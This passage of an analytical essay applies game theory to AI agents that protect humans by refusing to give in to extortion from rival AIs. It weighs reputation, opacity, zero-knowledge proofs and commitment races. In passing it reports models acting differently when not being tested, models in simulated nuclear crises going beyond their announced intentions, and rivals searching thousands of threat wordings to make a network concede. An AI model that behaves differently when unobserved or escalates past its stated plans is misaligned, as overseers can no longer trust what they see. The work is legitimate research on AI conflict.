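Tewolde and colleagues found repeated play and a reputation system less effective than the other remedies they tested. Repeated play lost much of its effect when the models kept meeting new partners, and a protector that hears from one rival after another is usually in that situation.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The models could therefore compare an opponent's past announcements with its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept to its announcements while the stakes were low but went beyond them once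 the stakes rose. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it knew a deadline was coming. No model ever chose to give in completely.

Both shifts make it harder to judge a protector by its record. A model's conduct in small disputes did not reveal its conduct in large ones, and a known end point changed its behaviour, as one would expect from Selten's argument. The findings are suggestive at best, because the games were few and all role-play. The experiment also concerned escalation between equals, not demands on a party that is protecting someone else. A more direct test would show a model in the rival's role a protector's history of refusals, vary the history's length and how well the model can verify it, and count how often the model still makes a threat.

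### What changes when the record belongs to an AI

When rivals know that 100 protectors run the same model, a pretender that refuses once can deter threats to the other 99, far more than the nine it needs to break even. This gives widely copied pretenders a strong reason to refuse, at least early on, and gives rivals a strong reason to leave them alone. Because even a pretender has this reason to refuse, a single refusal by such a model is poor evidence that it is sincere.

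A concession by one copy is also evidence about the others. If 100 copies each faced one threat, and each had a 1 per cent chance of mistakenly conceding, the chance of at least one concession would be 63 per cent, assuming the mistakes were independent. Real rivals might forgive one lapse, as kidnappers evidently did not conclude from the Iranian arms deal that Washington always makes concessions. But a rival that won a concession from one copy would at least know which wording to try on the rest.

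Retraining can lead rivals to disregard a model's record of refusals. Suppose that between one opportunity for a threat and the next there is a 15 per cent chance that the developer replaces the model, and that rivals ignore refusals by the old one. The future then counts for 85 per cent as much as the present, below the 90 per cent that a pretender needs to keep refusing. A pretender would therefore concede to the first threat, and a rival that doubted the model's sincerity would expect it to concede. Rivals could instead attach the reputation to the developer, reasoning that a company that trained one refuser will train another. That reputation would survive an update, but rivals would have to trust the judgment of a company whose managers, safety staff and customers may all change.

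Developers often announce in advance when they will retire a model. As that date approaches, a pretender has less reason to keep refusing threats, as in the last few rounds of Selten's game, and a rival could wait until then to threaten it. The attestation discussed earlier could show that the model with the good record is still running, but not that it still has a reason to protect that record.

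An AI's record is also easier to stage than a government's. A developer that wants its protector to look firm can set up a second AI, have it make thousands of threats a day without anyone getting hurt, and publish the refusals. Signed logs would prove that the protector's program gave those answers, but not that the threats were real. An AI that would give in to a real threat can produce such a log as easily as one that would refuse, so even a long log should not change a careful rival's estimate of whether the protector would give in. To count as evidence, a refusal would have to involve a rival that the developer does not control and a loss that an outsider can confirm, but the policy of refusing is meant to prevent such losses.

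A record of refusing small threats also may not show that a protector would refuse a large one. It might turn down 500 demands for computing time, each backed by a threat of 10,000 units of harm, and still concede when a rival threatens 1,000,000, because it would have to deter about a thousand later threats to make up for the harm from refusing. If such a large threat comes only once, there may be no later threats to deter, and a protector that was only pretending to be firm would also have refused the 500 earlier demands to protect its record.

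## Does opacity weaken deterrence?

A rival will rarely get a perfectly clear view of a protector's policy. It may misjudge code it has read, decide that a full inspection isn't worth the money, or see only what the developer chose to publish. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell published a result that seemed to show that even a slightly blurred view deters much less well than a clear one.

### A slightly blurred view

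Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) studies a leader who acts first and a follower who responds, with a small chance of misperceiving the leader's action. Turocy's *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016) works through Bagwell's numerical example. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Leader's action | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
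| Commits | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Does not commit | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader's payoff is 1 higher if it doesn't commit, whatever the follower does. So if both choose at the same time, the leader doesn't commit, the follower stands firm, and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's action perfectly, the leader commits, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees the leader's action correctly only 99 per cent of the time. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to commit. In such an equilibrium the follower would expect commitment, so if it saw a leader who had not committed, it would conclude that it had seen wrongly and give way anyway. The leader could therefore stop committing and get 6, because the follower would still give way. The same is true if the follower sees correctly 99.999 per cent of the time. If neither side randomises,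 the only equilibrium left is the one without commitment.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomisation. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, that comes close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. A theory of how players choose among equilibria also selects this one. In the example with 99 per cent accuracy, the leader commits 99 per cent of the time. The follower always gives way when it sees a commitment, and gives way about 49 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Because the leader occasionally fails to commit, the follower has a reason to pay attention to what it sees, which gives the leader a reason to commit.

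Turocy used software to find every equilibrium of this game when the follower sees the leader's action correctly 99 per cent of the time. There are three, in which the leader never, rarely or nearly always commits. The last exists as long as the follower sees the right action at least 75 per cent of the time.

### Reading errors in the running example

The same exercise works for extortion. The remaining figures on reading errors are calculated from the running example's payoffs, not taken from published results.

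Suppose a rival that always carries out its threats misreads a protector's code with probability e, whether the protector is a refuser or a conceder, and threatens only protectors that look like conceders. The sum is the same as for a rival that predicts the protector's choice, with e as the chance of a wrong prediction. Refusing is the better policy when

10,000e < 1,000(1 − e),

which means that e must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

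But the rival might reasonably ignore its reading. If it is sure that the protector concedes, it will treat a reading of "refuse" as an error and make the threat. The protector does better to concede to a rival that threatens whatever it reads, so the rival's belief is correct. This is an equilibrium for any e above zero, even one in a million. If the reading were perfect, the equilibrium would not be subgame perfect, because the rival would lose 500 by threatening a protector it knew would refuse.

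The good outcome, in which the protector refuses and nobody threatens it, holds up better than Bagwell's argument suggests. Bagwell's leader gives up 1 by committing, whatever the follower does, whereas a protector that nobody threatens gives up nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to abandon its policy. But it has no reason to keep the policy either, since a rival that is sure of the refusal would also dismiss a reading of "concede". The outcome therefore depends on a tie between the protector's payoffs from keeping and abandoning the policy. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that at least one outcome of a game with perfect observation always has a close counterpart when the noise is small, but only for generic payoffs, which are roughly those without coincidental ties.

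A few reckless rivals would break the tie. If one rival in a thousand threatens regardless of what it reads, and the others never threaten, the protector loses 10 on average by refusing and 1 by conceding, so it would rather concede. With e at 1 per cent, there is a mixed equilibrium much like the one van Damme and Hurkens found. The protector refuses about 199 times in 200. Ordinary rivals leave it alone when they read "refuse" and threaten it about 1 per cent of the time when they read "concede", which is just enough to make conceding no better than refusing. The protector loses about 11 per rival on average, compared with 1,000 in the bad equilibrium.

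Which equilibrium occurs depends on what rivals expect before they observe the AI. It seems to me more useful to ask about those expectations than whether rivals can observe it perfectly.

### When does a rival trust its own reading?

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain Bagwell's result by noting that a follower who is already certain what the leader has done gains nothing from looking. It therefore ignores what it sees, and the leader has no reason to influence it. They consider such certainty unrealistic because a follower will usually have some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. That doubt makes looking useful and commitment valuable again. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studied a leader who knows something the follower does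 not. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, commitment regains its value in that model even when nobody randomises.

For a protector, the relevant doubt is about what kind of AI it is. Suppose rivals think that some developers build true refusers and others build conceders, and that a share π of protectors are refusers. After a reading of "refuse", Bayes' rule puts the chance of a concession below one third when

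π > 2e / (1 + e).

| Chance of a misreading | Share of refusers above which a "refuse" reading deters |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% |

If readings have a 1 per cent error rate, a rival takes a reading of "refuse" seriously as long as it already thought that at least one protector in fifty was a refuser. The rival that gives up 10 to bluff stays away after the same reading only if it already thought that at least half of all protectors were refusers.

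Laboratory evidence also favours commitment. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students in Berlin play a game like Bagwell's for money, with a new partner in each round. The follower's information was accurate 100 per cent of the time in one group, 99 per cent in another and 90 per cent in a third, with 20 leaders in each group.

| Accuracy of the follower's information | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
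|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With a 10 per cent error rate, leaders at first behaved much as Bagwell's result predicts, then learned to commit. In an extra session of ten rounds at that rate, 3 of 11 leaders committed in the first round and 9 of 11 in the last. They learned to commit because followers mostly trusted the signal. When a noisy signal indicated that the leader had committed, followers refused to give way in only 16 of 212 cases, no more often than when they could see the action perfectly.

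A rival that behaved like these students would be fairly easy to deter. One that reasoned like Bagwell's follower would rely more on what it already believed, so a protector would need to change that belief before the inspection. The experiment is also weak evidence about the losses that matter most here, because a leader whose commitment failed lost a few marks, while a refuser that a rival misreads loses 10,000.

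### Paying to look, and failing to see

A fee for seeing the leader's action has the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) studies games in which the follower can pay a small amount to see that action exactly. In many standard games the leader then does no better than if nobody could see the action, because a follower that is already sure what the leader did won't pay to check. The advantage returns if the players are boundedly rational, for example if they usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, because the leader's occasional mistakes make checking worthwhile. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in a laboratory test commitment kept its value when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high.

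The effect of an observation fee also depends on what the fee reveals. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2007) compares two kinds of competition. In one, the follower can pay to see the leader's effort but not how effective it was, and the value of commitment disappears at any fee. In the other, the follower can pay to see the effectiveness but not the effort, and the value survives in full if the fee is small. The results differ because a follower can work out how hard the leader will try, and so has no reason to pay to see it, but cannot work out how effective the effort will be. Similarly, a rival may be sure that a developer tried to train its AI to refuse threats and still want to know whether the training worked. A protector would therefore gain more from making the finished model easy to test than from publishing its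 developer's intentions.

A first mover can gain even more from commitment when the follower chooses how precise a view of its move to buy. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) proves that such a contest has a mixed equilibrium in which the first mover earns more than it would if the follower could see everything for free.

A rival that fails to read the protector's code, and knows it has failed, does much less damage than one that misreads it. Suppose the rival reads the policy exactly with probability p and otherwise learns nothing, and the protector can't tell which has happened. In the running example, a protector facing a rival that threatens whenever it learns nothing loses 10,000(1 − p) on average by refusing and 1,000 by conceding. If p is above 90 per cent, refusing is better even against this rival. The rival can work that out, so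 it doesn't threaten when it learns nothing, and the bad equilibrium disappears. The protector therefore loses nothing if the rival has a 5 per cent chance of learning nothing, but loses 500 on average if the rival has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the policy and trusts what it reads. An inspection tool that reports "unknown" when it is unsure would be better for both sides than one that always gives an answer.

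### How much does a rival need to see?

A reading error is a simple kind of opacity. In practice, a rival might know only which company trained the protector, or how it answered some questions. Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to such cases, which they call partial transparency. Each program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief each possible program produces. At one extreme, the belief identifies the opponent's program with certainty, and at the other, it is the same for every program and so reveals nothing. Duclaux and colleagues treat the map as something a designer can choose.

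Their main theorem concerns undetectable deviations. A player has these if it could replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts in whatever way the player likes. If both players can do this, program equilibria in which neither randomises have exactly the same outcomes as such equilibria of the ordinary game, where neither player reads the other's program. The proof starts from any such program equilibrium and has one player switch to a look-alike that plays its best response to what the opponent is doing. The opponent's belief doesn't change, so neither does its action. If the player gains from the switch, the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

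They also prove a one-player version, which applies more directly to extortion. If the protector can swap a refusing program for a conceding one without changing what the rival sees, its answer in equilibrium must be its best response to the rival's action. So the protector concedes whenever a bound rival makes a threat. The peaceful outcome remains possible only because refusing and conceding are equally good when nobody makes a threat, the same fragile tie as before.

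Partial access still leaves room for such swaps. In an example from Duclaux and colleagues, a player sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, so the program's owner can change its behaviour on every other input without being detected. Models that recognise tests create the same gap, because they can behave differently when they are not being tested.

The definition also suggests how the protector could become believable. If there is even one program it could submit whose look-alikes all refuse to give in, it no longer has undetectable deviations. The protector can therefore keep some things hidden from the rival, as long as it shows something that a program that gives in could not.

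How much information is enough? Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight short programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and several that simulate their opponent or search for proofs about it. They varied two things:

- Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. With eight equally likely programs the uncertainty is three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 removes about 1.4 of them.
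- Caution is how much of the belief must fall on programs that deserve cooperation before a program cooperates. At a caution of 0.8, it must be at least 80 per cent.

They also used behavioural maps, which make programs that act alike hard to distinguish, and syntactic maps, which do the same for programs with similar source code. For each combination they listed the equilibria, then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

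| Caution | Transparency at which full cooperation appears, behavioural maps | Same, syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural maps and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, no population reached full cooperation. Nearly all ended in mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycled without settling. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, even full transparency.

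The thresholds for some pairings depend on an open mathematical question about how long certain proofs must be, and Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but some cautious programs also cooperate in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

The paper does not model extortion, and in its own application cooperation means collusion, which a designer would prevent by choosing less transparency. Still, a rival deciding whether to hold back has something like a level of caution. The rival that always follows through holds back if it thinks the protector is at least two thirds likely to refuse, and the rival that bluffs for 10 holds back only if it thinks refusal is at least 99 per cent likely. If the paper's pattern applied here, fairly limited information would deter the more dangerous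 rival, while deterring the bluffer would take almost complete transparency. The paper's numbers would not carry over, because they come from eight small programs.

### What a published rule gives away

So far, more information has mostly helped the protector. It can also help the rival, which can read any exceptions in a refusal policy and learn exactly what to ask for.

Suppose a protector refuses every threat except those of more than 100,000 units of harm, because its developer couldn't accept a larger loss. If the developer publishes this rule, a rival able to do that much harm will threaten just over 100,000 units and get what it demands. If the developer keeps the limit secret, the rival has to guess it. If the rival would still lose only 500 by carrying out the larger threat, and it thinks there is a one in five chance that its threat exceeds the limit, the threat isn't worth making.

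Secrecy works less well against a rival that bluffs. The rival could try 20 different threats at a cost of 10 each, and would come out ahead if the chance that one of them worked was above one in five. Secrecy also loses some deterrence against weaker rivals. A rival that could do at most 50,000 of harm would know from a published rule that it would get nothing, but it might make a threat if it knew only that there was some exception.

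A rival that can read how the protector tells extortion from trade can also write a demand that passes as trade. A published list of approved recipients would reveal the protector's business partners, whom the rival could impersonate or threaten in the protector's place.

Opacity is most useful for limiting how many threats a rival can test. Suppose one in 10,000 wordings of a threat would make a protector's neural network concede. A rival with its own copy of the network could try 30,000 wordings in private and would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. If it had to send each wording to the protector, and the protector cut off contact after 300, its chance would be about 3 per cent. This is a good reason for a developer to keep a network's weights secret even if it publishes the policy the network is meant to follow.

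But relying on secrecy is risky. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything but the key. A developer can easily replace a key, but dozens of engineers may know a refusal policy's exceptions, and some of them will leave. One successful extortion could also reveal an exception to everyone who hears about it.

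### Deliberate ambiguity

Some nuclear states are deliberately vague about when they would use their weapons. Britain, for example, says openly that it is ambiguous about the exact timing and scale. The argument is that an adversary that knows the precise rule also knows what it can safely do. Proponents of vagueness often cite a January 1950 speech in which US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded that June, although historians dispute how much the speech had to do with it.

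Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States warned Iraq of terrible consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism. James Baker, then Secretary of State, later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the response might be nuclear, although President Bush had decided that it would not be. Supporters of ambiguity count it as a success that Iraq didn't use its chemical weapons, but Iraq did set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, which the warning also covered.

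The political scientist Scott Sagan criticised this policy in *The Commitment Trap* (2000), arguing that even a vague nuclear threat commits the leader who makes it. If the adversary goes ahead anyway, the leader will feel pressure to retaliate so that later threats are believed, which makes nuclear war more likely. Supporters of a promise never to use nuclear weapons first add that a threat nobody believes deters little, and that being vague about it makes misunderstanding in a crisis more likely.

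The case for ambiguity is weaker for a protector than for a nuclear state, because the protector's adversary has less to lose. If an attacker stands to gain 1,000 and would lose 1,000,000 in a nuclear response, even a 0.2 per cent chance of that response is enough to deter it, so the state need only leave a little doubt about whether it would hold back. A rival that threatens a protector risks only 500, or 10 if it is bluffing. To deter it, the protector needs the rival to be fairly sure of a refusal, and ambiguity makes it less sure. Ambiguity would help the protector more if it concerned a further penalty, such as reporting the rival to its operators or cutting off trade with it. A rival that feared a large penalty could be deterred even if it were less sure of a refusal.

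### Showing one property and hiding the rest

A protector that stays silent also reveals something if other protectors could offer proof. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers should assume the worst about a seller's goods if the seller could prove their quality but doesn't.

Opacity protects a refuser only while enough other refusers are also opaque. Suppose that 80 of 100 protectors are refusers and 20 are conceders. If none of them proves anything, a rival puts the chance of a concession at 20 per cent and threatens nobody. If 50 of the refusers publish convincing proofs, 20 of the remaining 50 protectors are conceders, so the rival puts the chance of a concession among them at 40 per cent and threatens them all. The 30 refusers that couldn't prove their policy each lose 10,000.

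A protector could try to disclose information selectively. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study players who have private information and use programs that can read each other. A program can make its disclosures depend on the other program, for instance by revealing a fact only to a program that will respond in an agreed way. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, this allows outcomes that are still efficient once everything is known, without a mediator. They also construct programs that achieve such outcomes, and neither player could gain more than a small amount by switching to a different program.

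A protector could use this to show its full rule only to a rival whose code guarantees that it won't exploit the exceptions. The protector has to read that rival's code and be sure it is genuine, so the method works best between AI systems that are already open to each other. A rival that wanted to exploit the exceptions would decline to give that guarantee, and the protector would then need some other way to deter it.

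Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic proofs that let a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else, and they don't require the rival to cooperate in this way. To prove a property of a secret program, a protector would first commit to the program by publishing its hash. It would then write a formal proof that the program never releases anything to the rival. Finally, it would prove in zero knowledge that it has a program matching the hash and a valid formal proof about that program. The rival would learn that the property holds, but nothing about the program's customers, its other rules or how it works. The rival would still need attestation that the protector is running the program with that hash.

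In *zkPi* (2024), Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh present a tool they built for the most difficult step. It proves in zero knowledge that someone has a valid Lean proof, and they suggest using it to show that a secret program is safe. With four and a half minutes per theorem, it handled 57.9 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1 per cent of those in Lean's main mathematics library. It might well be able to handle a proof about a short program that controls transfers.

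Nobody has a formal proof that a large neural network always refuses to give in to threats. FlashProve can hide a network's weights, but each proof covers a single reply. If each request were 1,024 tokens long, a rival that wanted 300 refusals in a row to one kind of threat would spend about 85 minutes checking the proofs. It would also see all 300 replies, and might learn from them which wordings came closest to working.

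Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals which statement the protector chose to prove. If the protector proves that it will never hand over computing capacity or money under threat, but proves nothing about access to the power grid, a rival will demand access to the power grid. The protector can avoid this by proving one statement that covers everything it controls, but that statement is true only if its policy has no exceptions to hide.

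## What if the rival has already committed, or does not look?

Proof that an AI will refuse to give in deters a rival by convincing it that a concession is less likely, before it decides whether to make a threat. Even a perfect proof will not deter a rival that decided earlier, never examined the proof, could not follow it, or expects to gain from the harm itself.

Suppose a rival wants to impress onlookers by doing the harm. If their respect is worth 400 to it, it loses only 100 on balance by carrying out a threat, and its deterrence threshold falls from one third to one eleventh. If their respect is worth more than the 500 it loses by doing the harm, no proof can deter it. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suspects that ruthlessness backfires more often than not, because it makes others less cooperative and ends any chance of trade with the victim, but he thinks this is far from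 clear. Other AI systems could make ruthlessness more likely to backfire by pledging not to trade with any AI that carries out a threat. If a rival valued the respect at 600 but lost 1,000 in trade because of the pledge, it would lose 900 overall by doing the harm, and the protector's proof could deter it again.

### The race to commit first

A rival may deliberately commit before it looks. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, explains why in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who won't retaliate and might give in. Unless it has a reputation worth protecting, it will also give in to believable threats, because once a threat exists, giving in has better consequences. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards. When two of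 them meet, the one that commits first gets its way, so each has a reason to commit quickly.

Which side committed first depends on what each knew about the other when it chose, not on the clock. A rival that bound itself yesterday has no advantage over a protector that bound itself today without having heard about it. An agent can even put itself at a disadvantage by thinking, since once it works out that its opponent has probably made a commitment, it has a reason to yield. Each side is therefore tempted to bind itself while it still knows very little.

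In the running example, suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the protector has already bound itself to refuse. The rival expects to gain 250 on average by binding itself to threaten, so it does. The protector thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has bound itself. It expects to lose 500 if it binds itself to refuse, but if it stays flexible, any rival can take 1,000 from it, so it binds itself too. Both choices make sense given what each AI believed, but the humans are hurt.

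In Kokotajlo's example, two well-meaning AIs each think briefly about game theory and rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullies. But they adopt different formulas for a reasonable share of a joint gain, so a demand that one considers fair counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim this outcome is likely, and he is not certain it is a big problem. One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AI can make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, that it may be harder to retaliate against than a person, and that reputation may restrain it less. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but a toddler cannot bind herself to carry out such a threat.

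Kokotajlo argues that conditional commitments, such as refusing every threat except those on a list, may not avoid the problem. Choosing the list takes thought, and while thinking, the agent may realise that a certain kind of rival will threaten it whatever it does. If the agent is a coward, it will then add an exception for that kind. In the extortion table, the protector's program with this exception is the one that gives rivals a reason to bind themselves.

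### Would capable agents reward whoever moves first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the creators of functional decision theory, replied that a race happens only if agents behave foolishly when they meet someone who appears committed. He gave the example of two people dividing 10 dollars in the Ultimatum Game. Suppose he thinks 5 each is fair, but the other person has committed to taking 6 or leaving both with nothing. He would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other person would then make slightly less than 5 on average, and committing sooner would not have helped.

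Kokotajlo largely agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would handle the problem well, but he worried about the AIs that people will actually build. Experts asked today for an account of rationality would likely offer a theory that tells an agent to respond as well as it can to what others have already done. Developers might build that theory into an AI, or the AI might pick it up early from its surroundings. By the time the AI could make itself wiser, it might already be thinking about commitment races and be caught in one.

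Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that anyone knew how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory. A protector refuses regardless of what the rival has done, because rivals that respond to its policy will then leave it alone. By the same reasoning, a rival can threaten regardless of what the protector has done, because protectors that respond to its policy will then concede. Each strategy works against an opponent that adapts, but the result is disastrous when both sides do this. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he is not convinced by the usual arguments for expecting it.

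The two strategies may not be equally attractive. The rival loses something whenever it meets a refuser, and Kokotajlo points out that bullying is worthwhile only if most of the agents the bully expects to meet are cowards. Evolution and culture have given humans many defences against exploitation, such as anger and norms of fairness, and AIs may acquire some of them in training. Among agents with such defences, a bully would get into repeated fights, and the others might band together against it before it started bullying. Kokotajlo was optimistic overall, though he counted the problem among his top priorities.

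### Why updatelessness does not remove the problem

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that such an agent has only settled a trade-off in one particular way, though it may seem immune to a rival that has already committed.

Suppose a driver in a game of chicken plans to watch the other car and go straight only if it swerves. If the other driver finds out, he will go straight, because he knows that will make her swerve. If she instead commits to going straight whatever she sees, he can no longer make her swerve, but she will crash into anyone who has made the same commitment.

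An updateless agent makes this choice using the beliefs it had when it fixed its policy. Suppose some rivals are reckless and make threats regardless of the policy they read, while the rest threaten only conceders. With the running example's losses, a protector that starts out believing that 5 per cent of rivals are reckless will refuse, and one that starts out believing that 20 per cent are reckless will concede, even if the two have the same values and decision theory. Updateless rivals that start out believing that most protectors concede will commit to threatening, and some of them will meet protectors that have committed to refusing.

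Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to fear information, because it reacts to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this and said that the hard part is deciding which actions should depend on which information. No rule settles that for every set of beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash. More intelligence may not prevent this, because the opponents whose reactions an agent has to predict will be more intelligent too. He thought there was a less than even chance that most superintelligent systems would end up ignoring the same things.

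It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better over time. Soto compares an agent that stakes everything on its early beliefs to a gambler who bets too much and eventually goes broke. But an agent that adapts to everyone may lose most of its resources to those that exploit it.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI should avoid thinking in detail about what its adversaries may have committed to until it has found a good general policy. Developers can do much of this for a protector by fixing its refusal policy before it meets or starts to model any rivals.

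### Rivals that choose not to look

A rival could refuse to read the protector's code, proofs or messages, and a commitment it hasn't seen won't deter it. In the game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded, so if both are blindfolded, neither has a reason to do it.

Not looking has a price, however. When half of all protectors concede, a rival that reads their policies earns 500 on average, and one that threatens everyone blindly earns only 250. Blindness pays only if some refusers treat a blind rival more gently than one that has looked, on the grounds that their refusal can no longer influence it. If a share w of the refusers would give in for this reason, the blind rival earns

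250 + 750w,

which is more than 500 when w is above one third. A protector can therefore remove the reward for blindness by giving the same answer whether or not the rival has looked. That will not help the humans when a blind rival threatens them anyway, but it gives the next rival a reason to look.

Poulsen (2025) reports an experiment that tested this tactic with people. In the bargaining game they played, one player demands a share of a sum and the other then responds. A responder who sees a large demand does best to accept what is left, so the first player can demand nearly everything. Responders could commit beforehand not to see the demand, but they learned to do so only after a lot of practice. The physical order of the moves seemed to matter little in itself.

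The protector is in the same position as the responder, because the rival's commitment can hurt the protector only by influencing its decision. A protector could keep all information about a rival's commitments from the part of it that hands things over. A gate that checks only a list of approved recipients already works like this. The part that guards the humans should still see everything, because a warning of harm gives it time to move them.

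### Who gains when one side predicts better?

Being easy to predict can be an advantage. Baumann describes an advanced AI that can foresee what humans will do but is opaque to them. Some have argued that this benefits the humans, because they can make commitments that the AI will see and believe, while the AI's commitments cannot influence humans who have no way to check them.

So a fairly simple protector may be able to resist a much more capable rival, because the rival can see that it will refuse, while it cannot see whether the rival has bound itself. A clever protector facing a crude rival could see that the rival really would do the harm, and might concede for that reason. Kokotajlo makes the same point about agents that know more than their opponents. Yudkowsky thinks that reasoning that makes the weaker mind the winner has gone wrong somewhere.

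The advantage depends on the protector not acting on guesses. If it cannot read the rival but assumes that most rivals have already committed, it will concede anyway.

Baumann sees no obvious winner when each side can read the other perfectly. This fits the earlier table of programs, where both peace and extortion were equilibria. Better prediction on both sides makes commitments easier to believe, but it doesn't determine whose commitment prevails.

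### Rivals that cannot understand

Some rivals may be too simple to take in a proof. A reader of an essay on threats asked what a refuser should do about a boulder rolling towards it. Standing still on principle would be absurd, since the boulder's path doesn't depend on a prediction of who will move. The same goes for a charging animal. But if refusers get out of the way of boulders, a rival has a reason to become as much like a boulder as it can.

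A rival could commit in advance by sending a simple program with a fixed demand and no authority to negotiate, much as some companies leave complaints to staff who cannot grant refunds. The protector can still deter whoever sends such a program, even though it can't deter the program itself. It should ask whether anyone would have sent fewer of these programs if they had expected it to refuse. If so, it should treat the demand as a threat. If the program is a malfunction that nobody planned, conceding rewards nobody and may save the humans.

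In practice the protector will often be unable to tell a real malfunction from a deliberate threat. A rival that wants a concession will claim that its program has escaped its control, and a protector known to give in to malfunctions would soon face many such claims.

### Conceding some of the time

An AI that refuses every threat takes the full loss from each of these rivals. Mikhail Samin proposes a way to reduce that loss in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, which extends Yudkowsky's answer in the Ultimatum Game to threats in general. He suggests that the target concede at random, just rarely enough that making the threat is not worthwhile.

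Samin works through a game of chicken. Going straight while the other driver swerves is worth 5, swerving alone loses 1, a crash loses each driver 100, and both get 0 if both swerve. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If the other driver instead commits to going straight, Samin recommends swerving 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then gets 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85 on average, less than the 2 she would average with the coin toss. The driver who follows the rule loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if he never swerved.

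In the running example, the rival gets 0 if it makes no threat, so to deter it, the protector must make a threat worth less than 0 on average. Conceding 33 per cent of the time does this, because a threat is then worth 330 − 335 = −5. If the rival threatens anyway and carries out its threat whenever the protector refuses, the protector loses 330 + 6,700 = 7,030 on average, instead of the 10,000 it would lose by never conceding. The saving is much smaller than in chicken because this rival risks only 500 to gain 1,000, while Samin's driver risks 100 to gain 5.

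The protector's chance of conceding can safely be as high as the deterrence threshold of the rival it wants to deter. The last column of the next table shows how much a protector that conceded exactly that often would lose on average if a reckless rival made a threat it was sure to carry out.

| Rival that the policy has to deter | Concede less often than | Average loss to a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
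| Always follows through, at a cost of 5,000 | 83% | 2,500 |
| Always follows through, at a cost of 500 | 33% | 7,000 |
| Pays 10 to threaten, follows through one time in ten | 6% | 9,490 |
| Pays 10 to threaten, never follows through | 1% | 9,910 |

Easy bluffing therefore removes nearly all of the benefit. A protector that doesn't know which rival it faces has to use the lowest figure, and Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all.

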